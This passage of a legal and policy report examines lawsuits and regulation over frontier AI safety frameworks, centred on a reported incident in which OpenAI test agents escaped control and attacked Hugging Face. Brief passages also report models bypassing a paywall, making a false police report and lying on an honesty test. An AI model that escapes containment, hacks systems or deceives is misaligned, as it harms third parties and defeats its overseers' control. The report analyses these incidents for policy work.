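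California's courts have stretched public nuisance law before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court upheld liability against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But the paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended within days. Bonta has to show a continuing danger, so the 80 incidents and the monitoring failures probably help him more than the July attack.

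Other courts have been more wary of the theory. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, because it did not think public nuisance law should cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI could make a similar argument about AI research, but its position is weaker than Johnson & Johnson's in one respect, because the alleged danger comes from OpenAI's own experiments rather than from customers' use of a product.

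At his press conference, Bonta put the law more simply as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Neither of the two laws he relies on states this rule directly, so a judge would have to derive it from their broad wording and decide what "proper" means for a technology with few settled standards.

### Why California did not lead with SB 53

The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53. The caption cites only the UCL and the nuisance provision, and the penalty Xinhua reports is the one under the UCL. California therefore doesn't appear to be seeking the fine under SB 53. It could still use SB 53 in its UCL claim by arguing that OpenAI's practices were unlawful because they breached the act.

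One possible reason is SB 53's high thresholds for harm. Because the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, they rule out a claim for failing to report it, but they don't rule out a claim that OpenAI breached its framework. A false assurance about containing models could also violate the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control.

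A better explanation is probably the loose wording of the Frontier Governance Framework, which was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time. To prove that OpenAI breached it, Bonta would have to show that the framework applied to this test and that the mitigations were not appropriate. But under the UCL he can rely on anything OpenAI told the public, including promises in its older and more detailed Preparedness Framework.

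A UCL claim also avoids SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. Judges can consult decades of UCL decisions, while nobody knows how they will interpret SB 53. A prosecutor with a high-profile case therefore has good reason to start with the UCL.

The maximum fine is a less obvious reason than it looks. At $1 million per violation, SB 53's cap is 400 times the UCL's $2,500. But the UCL penalty applies to each defendant, and Bonta has sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The result depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations:

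- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation by each defendant, the maximum is $400,000.
- If the judge counts every Californian who read a misleading assurance, and a million did, the maximum is $5 billion.

The larger figure is far-fetched, since few people read technical documents about sandboxes. A judge must also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford. But counting violations by audience has produced very large penalties. The trial judge in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* found about 275,000 violations of the UCL and a companion false advertising law in the company's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and fined it $1,250 for each. In 2022, the appeal court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million.

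The older laws also allow a judge to change what a company does, which may matter more to the state than the money.

| | SB 53's penalty | UCL claim by the attorney general | UCL claim by a private plaintiff | Public nuisance claim by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, per defendant | None | None |
| Orders to change conduct | None in the act | Injunction | Injunction | Order to remove the danger, or to pay for its removal |
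| Other money | None | Restitution and, if the court agrees, surrender of profits | Restitution | None for victims |
| Must the plaintiff have lost money or property? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Good-faith defence | For statements only | No general defence | No general defence | No general defence |

Barmann writes that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists an injunction, abatement, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Restitution returns money that a company obtained improperly, so it would do little for Hugging Face, which presumably paid OpenAI nothing in connection with the hack. Surrender of profits also fits the case poorly, because an experiment that went wrong may not have earned any. Bonta would have to connect OpenAI's earnings to its assurances or to the speed it gained by cutting corners.

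The attorney general's office could still bring SB 53 into the case by asking to amend the complaint if OpenAI's documents revealed a clear breach of the framework. The office said in its October announcement that it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

### Other states use the same kinds of law

States that never passed an equivalent of SB 53 have turned to similar tools. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from states including Texas and Pennsylvania wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They warned that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records on the attack, earlier intrusions and staff concerns about testing. Because all 15 are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, interest in enforcement may survive elections better than the SEC's interest in ESG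 did.

The 15 also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. The request is understandable but hard to reconcile with safety frameworks, which depend on such tests. Without them, OpenAI could not easily tell whether a model had reached its High or Critical level, and would have to guess or assume that it had.

Florida had sued OpenAI before the attack, on 1 June. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state relies on its deceptive practices act and on public nuisance law, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, not escaped agents. Florida objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which a court could well call puffery, and to its much more concrete assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Boone counts at least eight states with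 suits over harm to ChatGPT users. Rulings in those cases could influence Bonta's case, because judges will have to decide which of OpenAI's safety statements are specific enough to mislead.

### The advocacy groups' suit

Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups filed their own UCL case in the same San Francisco court. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. No ruling is publicly known in this case either.

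The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they don't fully understand and can't reliably control. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the groups cite an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

The plaintiffs draw much of their evidence from the companies' own warnings. They quote Altman and Elon Musk on the possible end of civilisation, and Anthropic's admission to investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. That admission comes from a version of Anthropic's filing dated two days before they sued. Such warnings help Anthropic defend itself against claims by its shareholders, but the plaintiffs are already using them as evidence.

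The warnings support a claim that the companies knew about the danger, but they weaken any claim that the companies deceived the public, since it is hard to argue that a company hid the risk when it said its product might kill everyone. The groups may therefore do better arguing that the companies' practices were "unlawful" or "unfair" than that they were "fraudulent". Bonta has less of this difficulty because he has built much of his case on reassurances.

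### Can the groups sue at all?

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on the public's behalf. That year, voters passed Proposition 64 after complaints that lawyers were using the law to extract settlements from small businesses. A private plaintiff must now have suffered a real injury and lost money or property as a result of the practice being challenged.

Fear of a future catastrophe does not meet that test, but an organisation may be able to meet it another way. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer policy that threatened the association's mission. The court treated that time as lost property. The association had to have that mission already, and time spent on the lawsuit itself didn't count.

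The advocacy groups could point to staff who dropped other work to help people affected by AI systems. Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online, might show this fairly easily if it had to respond to chatbots. But the staff must have spent that time because of the practice in dispute, and helping families who use chatbots has little to do with agents escaping from a laboratory. The Alliance for Secure AI's mission fits the claim closely, but the companies will say that it warns about AI anyway, so their conduct didn't make it use any extra resources. The groups must also link their losses to each of the five companies.

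### Borrowing a law that only the state can enforce

If the groups have standing, they could argue that a developer's practices are unlawful because they violate SB 53. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, but that may not prevent the groups from bringing this claim.

In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use the UCL against shops accused of selling cigarettes to children, although only public prosecutors could enforce the criminal law on such sales. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court allowed customers to base a UCL claim on violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under that law directly. Proposition 64 changed who may bring a UCL case, but plaintiffs can still base one on a violation of another law.

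The exception is a law that actually bars private suits. California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly prohibits using it as the basis for a private claim under another law. SB 53 has no such provision. It reserves only the penalty for the attorney general, and it preserves existing remedies, such as those under the UCL.

The developers would argue that legislators chose a single enforcer on purpose, so that companies would not face lawsuits from many plaintiffs with conflicting readings of technical documents. That is a sensible policy argument, but the precedents favour the groups because legislators could have barred their suits in the statute and did not.

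Winning this point would get them less than they want, because SB 53 does not forbid developers to build dangerous models. A judge who found a breach could order a company to run a test it had promised, or to stop an activity it had ruled out in its framework, but a company that complied could carry on developing its models. If the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the judge might have nothing definite to order.

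To win a general freeze, the groups would have to persuade a judge that frontier development is itself unfair or breaks some other law. An appeal court held in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001) that judges may decline UCL cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a request to halt the work of five of the world's largest AI developers would be a clear candidate for refusal on that ground. The groups are asking a trial judge to impose, without a new statute, something considerably stricter than SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which the governor vetoed.

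## Illinois, New York, the EU and the White House accord: laws and pledges with outside checks

California sued OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and SB 53 does not require any official to routinely check whether developers follow their frameworks. Illinois, New York and the European Union have passed laws that involve outsiders earlier. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

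### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law largely follows SB 53, and its audit rule uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. Under the timetable in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration with the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later.

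The auditor must examine whether the developer has complied with its own framework. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains, the audit report must also assess in detail the developer's "internal controls", including how it chooses and empowers the senior staff who carry out the framework. The act does not define internal controls.

The second task may be more useful. An auditor can do little to check a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. But if the framework lets a safety officer stop a release, the auditor can ask whether that officer sees the test results in time and whether anyone has overruled the officer before.

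Summaries of the law differ on what the audit covers. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, describes it as an audit of compliance with the framework, while the Illinois Senate Democrats describe it as an audit of compliance with the law, which would also include matters such as incident reports. The passage DLA Piper quotes is about carrying out the framework, which favours the narrower reading.

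The auditor must be qualified and independent, with no financial interest in the developer. But the developer hires the auditor, and the fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, because otherwise nobody could do the audit. An auditor who wants next year's contract could face the kind of pressure that TÜV SÜD's engineer expected from Vale.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. It may first redact the report for the same reasons SB 53 allows. DLA Piper notes that the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so at first they may know no more than the public. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, which gives the attorney general time to seek the original in an investigation.

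Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audits could matter just as much in California. If a developer uses one framework nationwide and an Illinois auditor reports that it skipped a promised test, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 based on that report.

The auditor does not decide whether the framework is strict enough. A developer that promises little and does it could pass every year.

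### New York: a regulator that can write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became much milder before taking effect. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki.

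Hochul signed the Senate's version of the amendment, S8828. The Assembly's version, A. 9449, copies much of SB 53, including the duty to comply with the framework and the exemption for statements made in good faith.

California's SB 53 and New York's A. 9449 require frameworks on the same ten subjects, but their wording differs in a way that could matter in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks identical. However, SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while A. 9449 requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. California's legislators had removed similar words from SB 53. A. 9449 also penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, so New York could sue over a framework with too little detail. A judge would have to decide how much detail is enough, and the text sets no maximum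 level of risk.

#### Registration and incident reports

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three people officials can contact, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Developing, deploying or operating without one costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could easily afford.

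Registered developers also share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. Their payments can fund specialist staff, which attorneys general often lack.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. The 24-hour limit for incidents that put people in imminent danger is the same as California's.

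The shorter deadline applies only to events that the law covers. New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under New York's law either.

#### What the office can do

The office must review developers' incident reports. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. From 2028 it will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents.

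Its most important power is to make rules. It may consider requiring further reports or publications, such as information after an incident, and it may ask developers to send it their frameworks. New York could therefore demand better evidence without new legislation, although a developer might challenge a rule that went beyond implementing the act. In California, by contrast, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

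Under A. 9449, the department's office can impose fines only for registration violations. Penalties for other violations, including a developer's failure to follow its framework, require a lawsuit by the attorney general. The bill also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's records, though Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the department has broad "enforcement authority".

New York's higher fine for repeated violations can raise the maximum penalty. In the earlier example, a developer skipped four promised tests for each of two models. If a judge counted eight violations, the maximum would be $8 million in California and $22 million in New York. But New York's law doesn't specify how to count violations either.

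### The European Union: access to the model itself

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws do. It has no revenue test, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

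These duties bind every developer that puts such a model on the EU market. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

#### What a signatory must write

The safety and security chapter requires a framework to address at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must set measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model's current one, so that the framework covers a danger before the model poses it.

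The developer must also explain:

- which safeguards each tier calls for;
- when it expects to reach the next tier;
- when it will run additional tests during a model's life;
- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

SB 53 requires developers to describe thresholds but doesn't require the thresholds to be measurable. The code is also stricter about outside testing, which SB 53 leaves up to the developer. A signatory must have independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has searched properly and found no qualified evaluators.

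The developer still sets the tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But it must justify those choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code also forbids the developer to proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable.

#### What the AI Office sees

Signatories send the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of adopting or changing it. They must also send it a report on each model, normally by the time they release the model. If a developer raised a threshold the day before a release, as in the earlier example, the AI Office should know within about a week, while Californians might wait a month to learn of the change.

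The European public may learn less than the American public, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code also covers incidents that the American laws miss. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including a theft of model weights that harms nobody. It is less clear whether the duty would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the models involved were unreleased and a developer could argue that the AI Act governs only models on the EU market. The AI Office could answer that the code calls for signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life.

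#### Powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents through the AI Office. If those are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

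Article 93 also lets the Commission adopt a decision that legally binds a developer to safety measures it offered during talks about a systemic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the New York text contains a similar procedure for individual promises.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion. In the example of a company that gains $20 million by releasing a model early, that fine would outweigh the gain even if the chance of being caught were only 2%. But the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one early release, and it must consider how serious the breach was. It also has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which California's attorney general does not have to show when a developer violates its framework.

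The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, which makes it harder for a company to protect itself by withholding evidence.

The Commission is not publicly known to have fined any frontier developer in the first four months. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, since it can request documents without announcing it and a case could easily take longer than four months. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

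### The White House accord: dates without penalties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

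1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord goes further than the state laws in one respect. It says companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, during training as well as deployment. This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, even though nobody was injured.

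But the accord creates no legal requirement. Its text says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

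The promise to hire an auditor is easy to check, because in January anyone can ask a company to name the firm. Other promises are much looser. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed to arrange the review would still have kept its promise. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the deadlines that do exist don't specify what the minimum standards must contain.

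The auditor's qualifications are another weak point. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the accord, ran under the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements. The question is still reasonable, because without rules on who qualifies as an auditor, a company could hire a friendly consultant and still meet the December deadline.

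The government has some informal leverage. In October, its task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants federal contracts may hesitate to break a promise it made to the president.

The accord could also have legal consequences that its text doesn't mention. Missing the deadline would break no law, but a company could be sued if it told customers or investors that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was.

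### How the arrangements compare

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Much the same subjects as SB 53 | Ten subjects, described "in detail" | Four named risks and measurable tiers, for signatories | Controls on alignment and on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Who checks | An auditor the developer hires | A state office reviews reports | The AI Office and, for signatories, outside evaluators | An auditor the developer hires and a board committee |
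| Access to evidence | The state receives a redacted audit report | Incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk | Documents, the model and its source code | No right of access for the government |
| Publicity | Framework, audit summary and redacted audit report | Framework and a report on each model | Summaries, if necessary | No published audit required |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
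| Starting date | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026; minimum controls by 31 January 2027 |

The EU's arrangement is the strongest on evidence and penalties, but it depends on an authority that does much of its work in private. Illinois makes more information public. If an audit finds that a developer broke a promise, journalists and shareholders will learn of it even if no official acts, unless the developer redacts that finding.

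A developer covered by all four could use much the same definition of acceptable risk under each, because none sets a numerical limit. The EU comes closest to controlling that definition from outside, because the Commission can reject a developer's judgement and order further safeguards. In Illinois and New York, the state would have to argue that the developer had broken its own framework or failed to describe it properly.

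### Federal efforts to override state laws

A president can't repeal state AI laws by executive order, though Congress can override them by statute and courts can strike them down if they violate the Constitution. Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore pressures states indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and states that ignore the order risk losing federal broadband money, as Government Technology reports. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

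The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's law deals with unfair treatment of individuals, so a ruling against it would not necessarily threaten laws on catastrophic risk. Arguments about one state burdening companies that operate nationwide might apply more easily to those laws.

In mid-2026, Congress seemed to be moving towards overriding at least some state laws. Haug Partners reports that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft Great American AI Act and called for a single national framework. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws.

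Congress has not passed such a law, and the leading proposals have changed direction. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that none of the three major frontier AI proposals then in Congress, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect in January.

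New York and Illinois also let federal rules substitute for some of their own. New York's office may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. In Illinois, equivalent federal requirements could replace the state's rules on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify in Illinois, because the federal document must impose requirements and the accord is voluntary.

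If Congress later overrode state laws, the effect on safety frameworks would depend on the statute's wording. A statute aimed only at state rules for AI developers could end the duty to comply with a framework but leave general consumer protection law in place. California could still sue a developer for misleading the public about its safety tests, but no longer simply for failing to run them as it promised in its framework.

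## Why companies write vague commitments

American state laws leave most of a framework's wording to the company that writes it, and even the EU lets developers set their own risk tiers. Most companies use that freedom to include vague phrases such as "as appropriate". They may be hiding weak safety practices, protecting themselves from lawsuits, or admitting that nobody can be more precise yet. Another possibility, from economic theory, is that a company may have to be vague to be believed.

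### Why nobody believes an exact number

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what happens when someone with private information talks to someone who must act on it, and the message itself has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides on company disclosure, works through a simple version that fits an AI developer well.

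Suppose a developer's safety is a number between 0 and 1 that only the developer knows, with every value equally likely. The public wants to estimate the number accurately. The developer wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the true number. This gap, called the bias, measures the conflict of interest between them.

The developer can't simply announce its number. If people believed the announcement, a developer at 0.5 would announce 0.6. People who realized this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would announce 0.7, and the numbers would soon be meaningless.

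People can still believe a less precise statement. Suppose the developer says only whether its safety is below or above 0.3. People who hear "below 0.3" will estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above 0.3" will estimate 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A developer at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3, but claiming to be above 0.3 would raise the estimate all the way to 0.65. Since 0.15 is much closer to what it wants, it truthfully says it is below 0.3.

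At this bias, the developer can't use a third message. A developer on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their messages, which requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges fit if they are 0.3 and 0.7 wide. Three would need widths of more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1. At a bias of 0.01, seven ranges fit. At 0.25 or above, only one does, so the public learns nothing from what the developer says.

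The widest range is always at the top, where developers at 0.35 and 0.95 send the same message. A developer can therefore believably admit that its safeguards are poor, but one with excellent safeguards can't use words alone to distinguish itself from one with mediocre safeguards.

This hurts the developer too. In the model, its loss is the square of the distance between the estimate it gets and the estimate it wants. Before it knows its own number, its expected loss is about 0.04 with the two messages, but would be only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth. A developer may therefore sincerely want a law or an auditor to make it tell the truth, even though it would be tempted to exaggerate without one.

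Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a partial solution to the problem. A seller with two products who only wants to make a sale can credibly say which one is better, because neither answer makes the pair look better overall. In his example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, people might believe a developer that said its protections were stronger against biological misuse than against hacking, provided it had no reason to prefer that ranking.

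The model covers only a single conversation in which lying has no penalty and nobody ever learns the truth, whereas a developer that lies in its framework risks a scandal or a lawsuit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) found that messages can carry more information when lying is penalized. How much more information a safety framework can carry therefore depends partly on how severe the penalty is.

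### When silence gives a company away

Suppose instead that a trusted laboratory has certified a company's results, so the company can withhold them but can't falsify them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies would then publish almost all of their results, even if no law required it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this finding, known as unravelling, and the many reasons it fails in practice.

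Suppose a laboratory has given every developer a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If nobody publishes their score, customers assume each developer scored about 50, so those above 50 publish. Customers then assume the silent ones scored about 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions that the result depends on, and frontier AI violates several of them. One is that publishing itself carries no penalty. If the legal risk of publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points, only developers scoring above 40 will publish. A developer at exactly 40 ends up with the equivalent of 20 whether it publishes or stays silent, because 20 is also the average score of everyone below 40.

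Customers must also be willing to pay for any improvement in quality. But someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gains little from a lower risk of catastrophe, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Developers must also know their own quality, but they often don't because their tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable.

Dranove and Jin describe other failures that seem relevant to AI. Cigarette makers, even those with less harmful brands, all kept quiet about long-term harm because discussing it could have reduced demand for every brand. A company with good results today may not publish them because it fears having to publish worse ones later. An AI developer has particular reason to worry about this, since its next model will probably be more capable and therefore more dangerous.

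People may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which some players could reveal private information to others. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Feedback about catastrophic risk is rare, so the public may make the same mistake for years. Large investors and corporate customers are probably harder to fool because they can pay analysts.

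Compulsory disclosure solves part of this problem, but in some models Dranove and Jin review, companies that must publish all their findings investigate less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. SB 53 has a similar weakness. Developers must summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests will have fewer embarrassing results to report.

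### What lawyers advise

American securities law gives companies another reason to stay silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors accused a company of concealing how a new international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel would affect a subsidiary that stored fuel oil. SEC rules require companies to disclose known trends of this kind, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue for fraud over pure silence. Justice Sotomayor compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

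Silence still carries some legal risk. The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules, and buyers in a public offering can sue if the company left out required facts. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*, the Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence". If a developer has published biological test results for its last six models but publishes none for the seventh, investors could argue that the silence has a meaning and is therefore not a pure omission.

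Suppose a lawyer is reviewing three drafts of a company's public statement about a model. The first doesn't mention biological safeguards, and in most cases shareholders can't sue over that omission. The second says "we take biological risk extremely seriously", which is puffery, a claim too vague to sue over. The third says "our safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests", which gives shareholders grounds to sue if the true figure is 80%. Only the third tells customers anything useful, but the lawyer will want to know what the company gains by publishing it.

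SB 53 rules out the first draft, but it also makes precise commitments riskier, because its duty to comply has no good-faith exception. The second draft therefore looks safest, since it is almost impossible to breach.

Some companies go quiet when the law doesn't require them to speak. In 2022, South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies and found that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets beyond the minimum. The survey doesn't show how many of them feared lawsuits, and some may instead have feared bad publicity or had little progress to report.

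### Does the fine explain the wording?

For a safety test that delays a release, the earlier condition for a binding promise, p × L > G, becomes:

chance of detection × chance of proof × penalty > cost of delay

Under SB 53, only developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, can be fined. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these developers. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

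Suppose the smallest developer has promised a test that would delay a new model by two weeks. If the model would increase the company's revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $1.9 million in sales. If the developer skips the test, and there is a 50% chance that someone detects this and then a 50% chance that the attorney general can prove a violation, the expected fine is at most $250,000, or about an eighth of the lost sales.

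If the developer skipped eight tests and the judge counted eight violations, the expected fine would rise to $2 million, just enough to deter the developer. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would lose about $77 million from the same delay, so the judge would have to count more than 300 violations to deter it.

Vague wording mainly makes a breach harder to prove. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", the attorney general's chance of proving a breach might fall from one in two to one in twenty, which would cut the expected fine for one violation from $250,000 to $25,000. Breaches also become harder to detect, because outsiders don't know which tests to check for.

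But this calculation also suggests that SB 53's fines are too small to explain why companies write vaguely. If $250,000 is too little to make a developer run a test, saving $225,000 is hardly enough reason to weaken a document that its customers, staff and regulators read. Other legal risks are more likely to matter. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 could claim billions if its registration statement contained a material falsehood. A judge could order changes under the Unfair Competition Law, and a lawsuit could expose years of internal messages.

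Companies also write vague commitments to avoid the embarrassment of breaking clear ones. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

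Google's framework is vaguer. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the existing ones applied, then added that it had carried out others. Google may well have kept its promise, but a critic who thinks otherwise has to argue about what "material" means, which is harder than comparing 71.9% with 50%.

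### Honest reasons for leaving room

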